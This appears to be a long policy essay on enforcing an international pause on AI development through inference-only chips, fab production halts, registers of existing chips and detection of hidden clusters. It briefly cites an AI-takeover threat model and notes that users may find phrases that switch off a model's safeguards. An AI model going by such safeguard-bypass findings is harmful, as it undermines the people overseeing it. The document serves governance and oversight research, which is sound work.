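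Fixed weights are the best reply to this objection. Reinforcement learning needs attempts by the current model, which changes with every update. A chip with Llama 3.1 in its wiring can generate attempts only by Llama 3.1, which become less and less useful for training the model as it changes. A sound lock that accepts only signed weights has the same effect, because nobody has signed the weights that each update produces. The other designs don't offer this protection, because Groq's and Etched's chips can load the new weights after each update, and so can a small group of chips with slow links, since it doesn't need to send gradients back. If drafters are seriously concerned about reinforcement learning, they probably have to require fixed or locked weights.

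Adapters weaken even that reply. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning with adapters worked as well as changing all the weights, even at rank 1. A hardwired chip with open adapter memory could therefore run a model during training, as long as the training changed only the adapter. The reply works only if the adapter memory stays locked.

Developers can also use the output of an approved model with fixed weights to train another model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, and this training made them much better at reasoning. At The Kaitchup's figure for R1 on hardwired chips, generating 10 trillion tokens of such text would cost $760,000. A model trained to imitate another is usually somewhat weaker than its teacher, so this method is most useful for catching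 up. But developers can discard answers that fail a test and train only on the rest, which are better than the teacher's typical answers. A fixed model can also grade the answers of a model in training.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, account for this kind of leakage in a plan that would have AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power. Their example company uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers, and later trains on the output from 2 percent of that share. The paper appears to count that output as work on capabilities. A similar rule could cover inference-only chips, but an auditor would have to trace text from the chip that generated it to a training run that might be in another country.

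In the same example, the company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to research on capabilities and another 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers. If inference-only chips ran the classifiers and served customers, the older chips now doing that work would be free. Adding them to research would raise research's share from 64 to 87 percent, an increase of more than a third, without any new training-capable chips. No restriction on the new chips can prevent that, so governments would have to limit what the old ones do.

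AI research by approved models is harder to measure. The Washington think tank IFP, which examined the July letter's argument, found empirical support for the claim of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. Better methods would let every existing training-capable chip accomplish more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. After three more years at that pace, the existing chips could do training that would otherwise require about 23 times as many. Researchers achieved those gains while their own supply of chips was growing, so progress would probably slow under a halt, but cheap and plentiful AI researchers would tend to speed it up. The design of the chips doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

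### Approving and correcting models

Someone would have to decide which models may go into the permitted chips. The simplest rule would approve every model that existed when the treaty took effect. *The Closing Window* takes this position on inference because it assumes that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous systems did exist, its proposed agreement would require inspectors to look for prohibited uses, including AI research, or to verify that chips ran only approved models. Inspectors would have to do this even in small clusters, which the paper says may be prohibitively difficult. The paper's assumption about existing systems is hard to reconcile with IFP's finding, because a model close to automating AI research is already close to a use that the paper would prohibit. Approving every existing model could therefore undermine the pause from the start.

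Under a stricter process, the developer would first submit a model's weights, and evaluators would test the model for dangerous abilities, including skill at AI research. They would need to test the version that goes into the silicon, because rounding weights to 3 or 4 bits changes the model's behavior. The treaty body would then record that version's fingerprint, and inspectors at the fab would check the file used to make the masks against it. They could also run a fixed set of prompts on finished chips and compare the answers with the approved model's. For hardwired chips, this would move much of the work of verifying models from thousands of data centers to a few factories.

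Developers that keep their models' weights secret might refuse to take part, because a hardwired chip contains the weights in physical form. A well-equipped laboratory could in principle take the chip apart and read them under a microscope, and anyone who recovered them could continue training the model on older chips. Companies that publish their weights don't face this risk, so the first approved models in silicon might well be open ones, as Taalas's first model is.

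People could still use an approved model for forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests running classifiers over users' prompts, the model's tool use and its output to detect such research. Detection would be easier if inference were rare. A pause that allows inference on established models is harder to monitor because a busy data center is no longer a sign of cheating, as a reader commented under Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026).

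Approved models will also turn out to have faults. Users may find a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, or evaluators may discover a dangerous ability they had missed. Operators can deal with many faults without changing the model's weights, by filtering requests and answers, changing the standing instructions or giving the model up-to-date documents to consult. When that isn't enough, they could load a signed adapter onto a hardwired chip within days. Changing the base weights requires new chips. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months, but Willison guessed the lead time is quite long. The operator would also have to replace every chip already in use.

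Any correction to the weights or the adapter requires some training, so the treaty would have to specify how much is allowed. Adjusting the trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the computation needed to train it on 10 trillion tokens. Two hundred H100s, enough to hold the model's training state, could do this in 13 minutes. A limit near 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would allow most repairs. A much higher limit would let developers improve a model step by step and call each step a correction, particularly since reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with far less computation than the original training. Evaluators would therefore have to test each corrected version for new abilities as well as for the original fault.

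Hardwired chips do worst when approval has to be withdrawn. A programmable chip could require a fresh signed license every few months, and the treaty body could stop issuing licenses for a dangerous model. A hardwired chip could have a similar license check, but if the license weren't renewed, its owner would be left with hardware that can't run anything else. The treaty body would therefore face heavy pressure to keep the model approved, which is a good reason to hardwire only thoroughly tested models.

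A pause would make hardwired chips a much better investment than they are now. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the HC1. Better models appear every few months, so few customers want a chip that runs only an old one. Suppose that preparing a chip for one model costs $20 million and the manufacturer sells 1,000 chips a month. If customers move on after six months, the preparation adds about $3,300 to the cost of each chip. If the model stays near the frontier for five years, it adds about $330. The manufacturer could also afford to adapt the circuits more closely to that model, which would make the chips faster and cheaper to run. Most of this advantage would disappear when the pause ended and new models arrived, so investors would want to know how long governments meant the pause to last.

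## Stopping production at the few firms that can make the chips

A halt has to take effect at the few factories that make the chips. Any plausible treaty would ban Nvidia's B200 data-center chip, for example, but Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers design the B200 with software from a few suppliers, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and send the design file to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC uses the file to make a set of masks, then uses the masks to print the circuits onto wafers.

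TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest layers of its chips. A laser produces the light by striking droplets of molten tin, and mirrors direct it to the mask and then to the wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. It assembles them in one town, Veldhoven, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China.

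A wafer spends about three months in the fab. The B200 contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of roughly 800 square millimeters each, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 70 percent of them work, a wafer yields 42 good dies, enough for 21 chips. The market researcher TrendForce estimated that TSMC had 71 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Samsung and Intel also have EUV fabs but make relatively few AI chips.

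Three companies make the HBM. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix shipped 62 percent of it in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 percent and Samsung 17 percent, though Samsung gained ground later that year. Each B200 needs eight stacks. TSMC mounts the two dies and the stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a form of advanced packaging that it calls CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative at comparable scale or yield. TSMC does this work at about five sites in Taiwan, with some help from subcontractors. The chip then goes to one of many server assemblers and becomes much harder to track.

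### What the concentration proves

Eichengreen and colleagues infer from this concentration that governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion about feasibility in their July 2026 study, because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers exist. But they treat a halt as a last resort. Their main plan is to track every new chip from the fab to a monitored data center, and they think the same concentration would make tracking effective enough that a halt would be unnecessary.

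*If Anyone Builds It* estimates that replacing the supply chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade. The estimate is a prediction, and the book presents its ideas as a first draft. China began working on a replacement well before any pause and already makes AI chips without EUV machines. The evidence that production is concentrated in a few firms is much stronger, since ASML's monopoly and the short list of HBM makers are public record.

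Because the companies are concentrated in a few countries, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States could together stop nearly all production outside China. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, and those might well prevent a halt before any technical problem did. Writers who favor a pause have focused on chip production anyway. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that stopping AI requires targeting the chips, and the forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* compares the chip supply chain with that of uranium, because fabs are harder to hide than data centers.

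None of the eight existing treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare combines a cap on chip production with fab inspections, which is roughly what a hard pause needs. Six would track production, two would cap it, and three would send inspectors into fabs.

### Where to stop the line

Governments could stop production at several points in the supply chain. An ideal point would have few sites to monitor, stop AI chip production quickly and leave other products unaffected, but none meets all three criteria. The site counts below are approximate and exclude China.

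| Control point | Main companies | Sites | Delay before AI chip output falls | Other products at risk |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | 20 or more | Months | Nearly all chips |
| EUV machines | ASML | 1 | Years | Future growth of all advanced chipmaking |
| Processor fabs | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | About 12 | About 4 months | Phones, computers, servers |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Fewer than 10 | Weeks, once stocks run out | Scientific computers, some network equipment |
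| Advanced packaging | TSMC and subcontractors | About 10 | Days | Some network and server chips |

*Building the pause button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists wafer makers among the industry's choke points, but cutting wafer supply would affect washing machines and cars as well as AI. ASML has by far the fewest sites, but it had sold around 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, and those would keep printing chips even if it sold no more. Controlling ASML matters mainly in a long pause, when it would keep new fabs from opening outside the treaty.

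Advanced packaging lines and HBM plants are much better places than processor fabs to stop production of the B200, because phones need neither advanced packaging nor HBM, and a processor without its memory is of little use for training. But some training-capable chips don't need them either. The RTX 5090 gaming card uses ordinary graphics memory and packaging, and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor has no HBM. Closing only the packaging lines and HBM plants would give designers a strong reason to move toward chips like these. Inspectors therefore have to work in the processor fabs too, where mistakes would do the most damage because the fabs also make phone chips. Smartphones brought in 29 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and AI accelerators less than a fifth.

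### The halt, step by step

A treaty would first have to deal with the rush to stockpile chips before it takes effect. Huawei stockpiled Samsung's high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024, and AI companies would probably do the same with finished chips if they had six months' notice. Governments could discourage this by treating every chip made after the signing date as banned, even if the halt began later.

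On the first day, fabs would stop starting wafers for any design that inspectors hadn't approved, and packaging plants would stop joining banned processors to HBM. The fab order would cancel production of Nvidia's and AMD's data-center chips and of those that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design for themselves. The packaging order would cause most of the immediate drop in output, because plants could otherwise keep packaging chips from the fabs' last wafers for months. Inspectors would collect the masks for the banned designs. They would also have to watch the mask shops, because a company that kept the design file could have new masks made within weeks.

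Half-finished wafers can't be turned into phone processors, because the first layers fix where every transistor sits. If AI companies had been starting 10,000 wafers a month, about 30,000 would be partway through the three-month process when production stopped. If completed, they would yield 630,000 B200s. The wafers cost about half a billion dollars at $18,000 each, but the chips would sell for some $22 billion at $35,000 each, so the owners would press hard for permission to finish them. Governments could allow that, which would give AI companies several more months of new training hardware. They could store the wafers under seal, which would make it easier to restart production but would leave a government that broke the treaty with a reserve of nearly finished chips. Scrapping the wafers is safest, and compensation for the wafers alone would be small by the industry's standards.

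Each production line's next product depends on which inference-only design the treaty permits. Processor fabs can switch most easily, because the machines that print a B200 can also print laptop processors or hardwired chips like Taalas's. But they would need approved designs, and a new processor usually takes years to design. Taalas's two-month figure applies to putting a new model into a chip whose circuits already exist. Fabs might therefore run below capacity for a year or more unless permitted designs were ready before the halt began.

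HBM makers could return to ordinary memory. According to Micron, HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each wafer they switched would supply about three times as much memory, which would go to phones and computers. This would be welcome, since demand from AI companies contributed to a memory shortage that began in 2025. Packaging plants would lose the most. Hardwired and Groq-style chips need no HBM and little advanced packaging, so many packaging lines would stand idle.

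Accounting would be more complicated if the treaty allowed an inference chip with HBM, because the HBM plants would stay open and inspectors would have to match the stacks leaving them with the stacks in permitted chips. If each permitted chip used six stacks, for example, 600,000 stacks should yield 100,000 chips, less an agreed allowance for faults. Eighty thousand missing stacks would be enough for 10,000 B200s. The stacks would be fairly easy for inspectors to count because they are expensive parts that a few companies sell to a few customers.

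### Telling a phone chip from an AI chip

The same TSMC lines print processors for phones, laptops and data centers, sometimes in the same week. *If Anyone Builds It* says that these products differ enough for inspectors to make sure a fab is printing only chips that aren't specialized for AI. This is true for most of the products. A phone processor measures about 100 square millimeters, so a wafer holds several hundred, compared with 60 of the B200's dies, and the difference is visible without a microscope. The AI circuits in a recent iPhone perform 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 280, compared with 15,800 for an H100.

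Chipmakers can easily disguise size, though, by splitting a chip into smaller dies. AMD's MI300X, a powerful data-center chip, does its arithmetic on eight dies of about 115 square millimeters each, and a wafer of those looks at first sight like a wafer of phone processors, so an inspector has to examine the layout. Most of an AI die consists of the same arithmetic block repeated many times, while a phone processor has separate areas for general-purpose cores, graphics, camera and other functions. Inspectors can also check the memory connections, because a die that connects directly to HBM needs 1,024 data lines for each stack, while an iPhone's processor has 64 for all its memory. In chips like the MI300X, those connections are on a separate die, so inspectors would need to see every die that goes into a package.

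Inspectors could examine each chip design once instead of checking every wafer, because fabs reuse their masks and their software records which masks printed each wafer. Inspectors could take a fingerprint of the approved mask file and then check that the fab used only masks made from it. The main obstacle is protecting the companies' secrets, since the layout of a new processor would be very valuable to a rival. To protect them, inspectors could compare the files inside a sealed room at the fab and take out only the result.

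Random checks would guard against false records. Suppose a fab processes 100,000 wafers a month and tries to slip in enough for 100,000 B200s over a year. It would need about 4,800 wafers out of 1.2 million, or one in 250. The chance that a random sample of *n* wafers misses all of them is

(1 − 1/250)ⁿ

If inspectors sample 750 wafers, the chance of missing every prohibited one is about 5 percent. Sampling two wafers a day would be enough, provided that the inspectors choose them and the fab can't keep any wafers out of the count. To prevent the fab from doing so, the agency would also need to compare the number of blank wafers delivered with the number of finished and scrapped wafers that leave.

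Huawei's use of intermediaries to order chips from TSMC shows why inspectors shouldn't rely on customers' declarations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that these orders had led TSMC to make more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, despite American sanctions. The connection became public only after outside analysts opened a Huawei product and found TSMC silicon inside. An inspector who compared the layout with Huawei's known chips might have recognized the design before TSMC made the first wafer.

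Inspectors would still face borderline cases, mostly gaming cards and large laptop processors, where applying the treaty's thresholds would be harder than recognizing the chip. They could check products again at the packaging plants. A product that leaves the fab as a phone processor should end up in a phone package with one small memory module, so a plant that mounts eight such dies next to HBM is clearly not making phone processors.

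### China's separate supply chain

Most of these controls do not reach chip production inside China. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes them, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is developing HBM to go with them. Without EUV machines, SMIC prints fine layers in several passes with older ASML equipment, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40 percent of Ascend 910C processors worked.

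Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, some of them with dies that TSMC had already made. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) looked like the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks per chip.

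Even these numbers are large enough to matter for a pause. A 910C does 16-bit arithmetic at about 80 percent of an H100's speed. If 600,000 of them worked together at the same efficiency as the H100s in the earlier examples, they could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about a month. In practice they would take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature and so large a cluster is difficult to run. But if China did not join the halt, it would still add that much training hardware every year while its rivals added none.

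Foreign governments have some leverage if China refuses. SMIC's older machines need foreign parts and service, and much of its specialized chemical supply comes from Japan. Cutting these off would slow production but not end it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes Chinese policies that are shrinking this leverage by steadily pushing foreign suppliers out of the domestic market. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt a rule from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that any fab inspectors can't track must stop production, but only Beijing could enforce it in China.

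If China did join, inspecting its factories would be manageable. SMIC makes its most advanced chips at a few sites, and inspectors could read the layouts as easily as TSMC's. The harder question is whether each side would believe the other's inspectors. In their study, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the controls work and do not model how the United States and China would check each other.

### Could a government build a secret fab?

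Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no government can secretly make frontier AI chips today, because such a fab would be too large and complex to build covertly. They expect this to remain true for the coming years. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, simpler chips made in smaller fabs could be enough, and a secret fab would become feasible. They argue that even then the fab would be bigger and easier to find than hidden clusters that could do the same damage, so the search for clusters would fail first.

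The complexity of chipmaking probably protects a pause more than the size of fabs does. A line that processes 1,000 wafers a month has about a hundredth of a large fab's capacity, but at the yield assumed for TSMC it would still produce 252,000 B200s a year, or 126,000 at half that yield. A government could conceivably fit such a line into an unremarkable industrial building. It would still need nearly every kind of machine that a full-sized fab has, engineers who could make them work together, a secret source of HBM and a secret packaging line. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Tracking equipment would probably be more useful for finding a small line than looking for large buildings.

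China has provided two partial tests of whether chipmaking can be hidden. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was building a network of fabs under other companies' names, and in 2025 the Financial Times used satellite images to identify three sites in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei. Outsiders could see the buildings, but took much longer to establish who was behind them. The second case is less reassuring, because a machine that fills much of a factory floor stayed out of the news for most of a year. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, had finished a prototype EUV machine in a secure Shenzhen laboratory early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

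A government that wanted to break the treaty could do so openly, by expelling the inspectors and restarting a known fab. The forum post *AI breakout time* takes its standard from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. By that standard, an idle fab is a weak barrier, because with its masks and materials ready it could deliver finished wafers in three months, and an intact packaging line could turn them into chips a few weeks later. Iran had to move about 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage. The closest equivalent for a chip treaty would be removing the machines that attach HBM to processors, which phone makers don't need, and storing them in another country.

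## Dealing with the training chips that already exist

Halting production would leave owners with the chips they already have. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, quotes the executive summary of the Berkeley group's full report on its "hardwired pause" design. The group would gradually replace most or all existing chips with inference-only ones because, it argues, nobody could practically train a frontier model on the replacements, even after stealing or seizing them.

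One question in the summary is whether such a pause could last at least a decade. The old chips would remain the main hardware for both legal and illegal training until the phase-out was well advanced. The danger this poses depends on how many of these chips exist.

### The size of the stock

Epoch AI counts the stock in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's arithmetic speed as a multiple of the H100's. It estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A few American technology companies owned more than 60 percent, and Google alone had about a quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grew at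 the same rate, it would reach nearly 40 million by the end of 2026. The calculations below use 40 million, an extrapolation that could easily be off by 25 percent.

Chips wear out too slowly for the treaty to rely on wear to remove the existing stock. While training Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty high-bandwidth memory in 54 days, an annual rate of about 9 percent. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, 62 percent of the chips would still work after five years and 39 percent after ten. The real losses are probably smaller, because a restart or repair fixes many faults.

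Owners usually retire chips because better ones are available. Microsoft rented out its main line of machines with Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip, until September 2025. A Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. During a hard pause nobody could buy a better training chip, so owners who wanted to train would have good reason to keep old ones running.

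### What the stock could train

If each H100 sustains 40 percent of its peak speed, as it might in a well-run cluster, 100,000 of them deliver about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, would take them about 290 days. The table scales this to different shares of the stock.

| Share of the stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP |
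|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 40 million | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 10% | 4 million | 7 days | 72 days |
| 1% | 400,000 | 72 days | 2 years |
| 0.25% | 100,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 2 years | 20 years |

The top rows are upper limits, calculated as if chips of different makes and ages could work together as efficiently as one cluster of H100s, although the chips are spread across many data centers and most are busy with other work. The lower rows are more realistic and more worrying for a treaty.

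In the summary Weinberg quotes, the group argues that, barring an unforeseen breakthrough in methods, an evader would need a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity for months or years to research and train a model that significantly advances the frontier. This would be too optimistic for a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which 1 percent of the stock would finish in ten weeks, but advancing the frontier takes much more than one run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs of the models it released. If the final run of a new frontier model took 10²⁸ FLOP and the experiments took four times that, an evader would need about ten years with 1 percent of the stock, or one year with 10 percent. The group's claim is plausible at that scale, but it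 depends heavily on how much computation the next model needs.

The effect of the halt itself is easier to calculate. If the stock would otherwise double every nine months, it would grow in two years by a factor of

2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3

A two-year halt would therefore leave the stock at about one sixth of what it would have been. This estimate leaves out inference-only chips and assumes that the halt takes effect at once, that sales would have kept up their recent pace, and that few chips fail or leave service. Over five years, the same formula gives about one hundredth, though shortages of power and money would probably have slowed growth long before then. The halt would keep the stock from growing but would not remove the 40 million H100-equivalents that already exist.

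### From leaving chips alone to destroying them

Governments could leave the existing chips alone. This would be the easiest arrangement to negotiate, because inspectors would have nothing to check outside the factories, but it would permit several more years of frontier training. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the estimate for Grok 4, in about five months. Some developers would run short of chips for experiments, and progress would probably slow but not stop.

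Any stronger control would need at least a register of existing chips. Owners would declare the serial number and location of every training-capable chip, and inspectors would check that the declared chips are where they should be. Checking a random sample would make inspections affordable. If 1 percent of the declared chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

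A chip can also help prove its location. An inspector's server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of at most 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software for its chips.

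Undeclared chips are the harder problem, because random checks can't find them. Inspectors would have to compare the register with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and cloud companies. Those records would need to be very accurate, because an error of 2 percent would amount to 800,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 36 days.

Gathering the chips in monitored data centers gives inspectors fewer places to watch. *The Closing Window* considers an agreement in which hardware monitoring in these centers would check for forbidden training and guard against tampering, and only monitored centers would receive new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits unmonitored groups of chips to 16 H100s, which can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a five-thousandth of the compute in a 10²⁷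 FLOP training run. Most of the world's chips wouldn't have to move because cloud companies already keep them in large data centers, but the many small clusters in universities and ordinary businesses would.

Sceptics doubt that inspectors could monitor a data center run by a hostile government. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports their view that China could fake workloads, extract secret keys from the hardware or flip bits in a chip with a laser, and that a slowdown may have to wait years for better technology. AI Frontiers replies that low-tech methods are enough to verify limits on AI development. This is probably right for crude limits, because an inspector can count racks, seal a door and see whether a cable connects two rooms without trusting any software. The sceptics' worry applies more to fine distinctions, such as whether a cluster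 is correcting an approved model or training a better one.

A treaty could restrict the old chips to inference by changing the hardware around them. A typical H100 server has eight chips joined by fast links, and network cards that connect it to other servers. If inspectors removed the fast cards and left one slow connection to other servers, the eight chips could run a much larger model than they could train. Inspectors would seal the servers, then return to check the seals and look for new cards. An owner who broke the seals could reinstall the cards in a few weeks, so the checks would have to be frequent.

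Cutting the fast links between racks works much less well for the newest hardware. Nvidia sells racks in which fast links join 72 chips of the B200's generation. Each chip has about 190 gigabytes of memory, so one rack has nearly 14 terabytes, enough to hold the training state of a model with more than 800 billion parameters. Each rack could train its own copy of the model and average its changes with the others only occasionally, over slow links. Inspectors would have to cut the links inside the racks as well, which would make the racks worse at running the largest approved models.

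Inspectors could also check what the chips compute. The operator would log every token its models process, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on their own machines to confirm that the answers match. Inference should take two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so inspectors could calculate how much arithmetic the logged work required. If that work accounts for only part of the chips' working time, the operator would have to explain the rest. The method is imperfect because chips often wait for memory during inference, which leaves spare arithmetic capacity that a cheating operator could try to use.

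An audited limit on training could be a transitional step. Besides disclosure, Larsen and Dean propose moving computing power from capabilities research to other uses. In one version of their example, capabilities research falls to 19 percent of the company's computing power and serving customers rises to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by one year an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to prepare something more durable.

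Retiring the chips is the only option that removes the hardware. Inspectors would match serial numbers against the register and watch the destruction. They would have to test the chips first, because an owner could hand in broken ones and keep those that work. Starting with the oldest chips would be inexpensive but would remove little computing power. If the stock has doubled every nine months, chips more than two years old make up only about a sixth of the total. To remove much more, a phase-out would have to include recent chips, which their owners will least want to give up.

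Retiring the chips also protects against a government openly seizing a monitored data center. A government that took over a site with one million H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 29 days without smuggling any chips. *AI breakout time* adds that the more capable AI is when governments pause, the less time a violator needs to reach a dangerous level. The risk of seizure is the strongest reason for the Berkeley group's plan to replace the chips. But fabs may need a year or more to mass-produce inference-only chips, and the old ones serve customers in the meantime. The treaty would therefore probably have to begin by registering chips and monitoring data centers, even if it eventually aimed to destroy most of the stock.

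### Finding a hidden cluster

During a production halt, the obvious source of chips for a hidden cluster is the existing stock, and smuggling into China suggests how many could go missing. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, including the equipment around it, the 1.5 gigawatts in the SemiAnalysis study by Nanos and colleagues equals about 1.5 million H100s, or almost 4 percent of a stock of 40 million. Together, those chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 19 days.

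Earlier estimates were far lower and very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. With a range that wide, inspectors who started a register from sales records would know that many chips were no longer with their official buyers, but not how many.

The comparison somewhat understates what a treaty could do, though. American export rules are meant to stop chips at the border of a country that wants them, and for years the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export control officer covering all of Southeast Asia. Under a hard pause, China would be a party to the agreement and inspectors would work inside the country. Most of the smuggled chips are also in commercial use, and their owners have little reason to hide them from the Chinese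 government. Beijing could probably find most of them if it wanted to, but if it didn't, they would be readily available for a secret project.

Electricity use is the best physical clue. By the same ratio, 100,000 H100s need about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and measure its heat at night. Newer chips do the same arithmetic with about half the electricity, but the resulting 50 megawatts would still be well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

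An evader could avoid that limit by dividing the cluster. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would need 5 megawatts apiece and could pass for factories or ordinary data centers. Training over slow links between sites would be somewhat less efficient. Each additional site would also need technicians, guards and a plausible reason for its electricity use, so more people would know the secret. Inspectors would therefore look at utility records, purchases of transformers and network equipment, and the careers of AI engineers who have disappeared from public view. A treaty could also pay and protect informants. None of these methods is certain to find a cluster, but the evader would have to escape all of them for as long as the project lasts.

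How long the project takes matters as much as the size of the cluster. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of finding the cluster, they would catch a three-month project 14 percent of the time and a three-year project 84 percent of the time. Anything that shortens the project therefore gets the evader a result sooner and gives inspectors less time to find the cluster.

### Growing computing power and the agreement clock

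*Agreements Have a Clock* builds a model of this problem with two countries. The leader is six months ahead. Both agree to pause, and then the follower secretly resumes work. Its monthly progress has two parts:

progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The first part of the follower's progress comes from its own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows. In the paper's main example, computing power doubles every six months even while both sides obey the agreement. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so that speed doubles once a year. The second part is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it provides most of the progress at first and contributes less as the follower catches up.

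At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If it waits before cheating, the gap stays the same but its own research is faster. The table gives the time it would need to catch up and the monthly rate of discovery that would deter it.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Discovery rate needed, per month |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% |
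| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% |

The required discovery rate is found by comparing the payoffs of cheating and cooperating. A government that cheats and escapes discovery gains more than it would by cooperating, while one that inspectors catch in time ends up in a race that leaves both countries worse off. The threat of that race deters cheating if discovery is likely enough. But monitoring costs money, and in the example neither country will pay for a discovery rate above 5.6 percent a month. The required rate passes that limit after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold through month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

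A production halt removes the growth in computing power that limits how long the agreement can last. Setting that growth to zero in the paper's equations raises the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to about 15 months, because its research no longer speeds up during the secret project. More importantly, the catch-up time stays near 15 months however long the pause lasts. The required rate of discovery therefore stays near its starting level, so the agreement has no time limit in this model.

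The stock available for research could still grow a little as inference-only chips took over serving customers. A developer like the one in Larsen and Dean's example would gain about a third more computing power for research, which in the model cuts the catch-up time from 15 months to about 14. This gain would happen only once, so it is a far smaller problem than steady growth.

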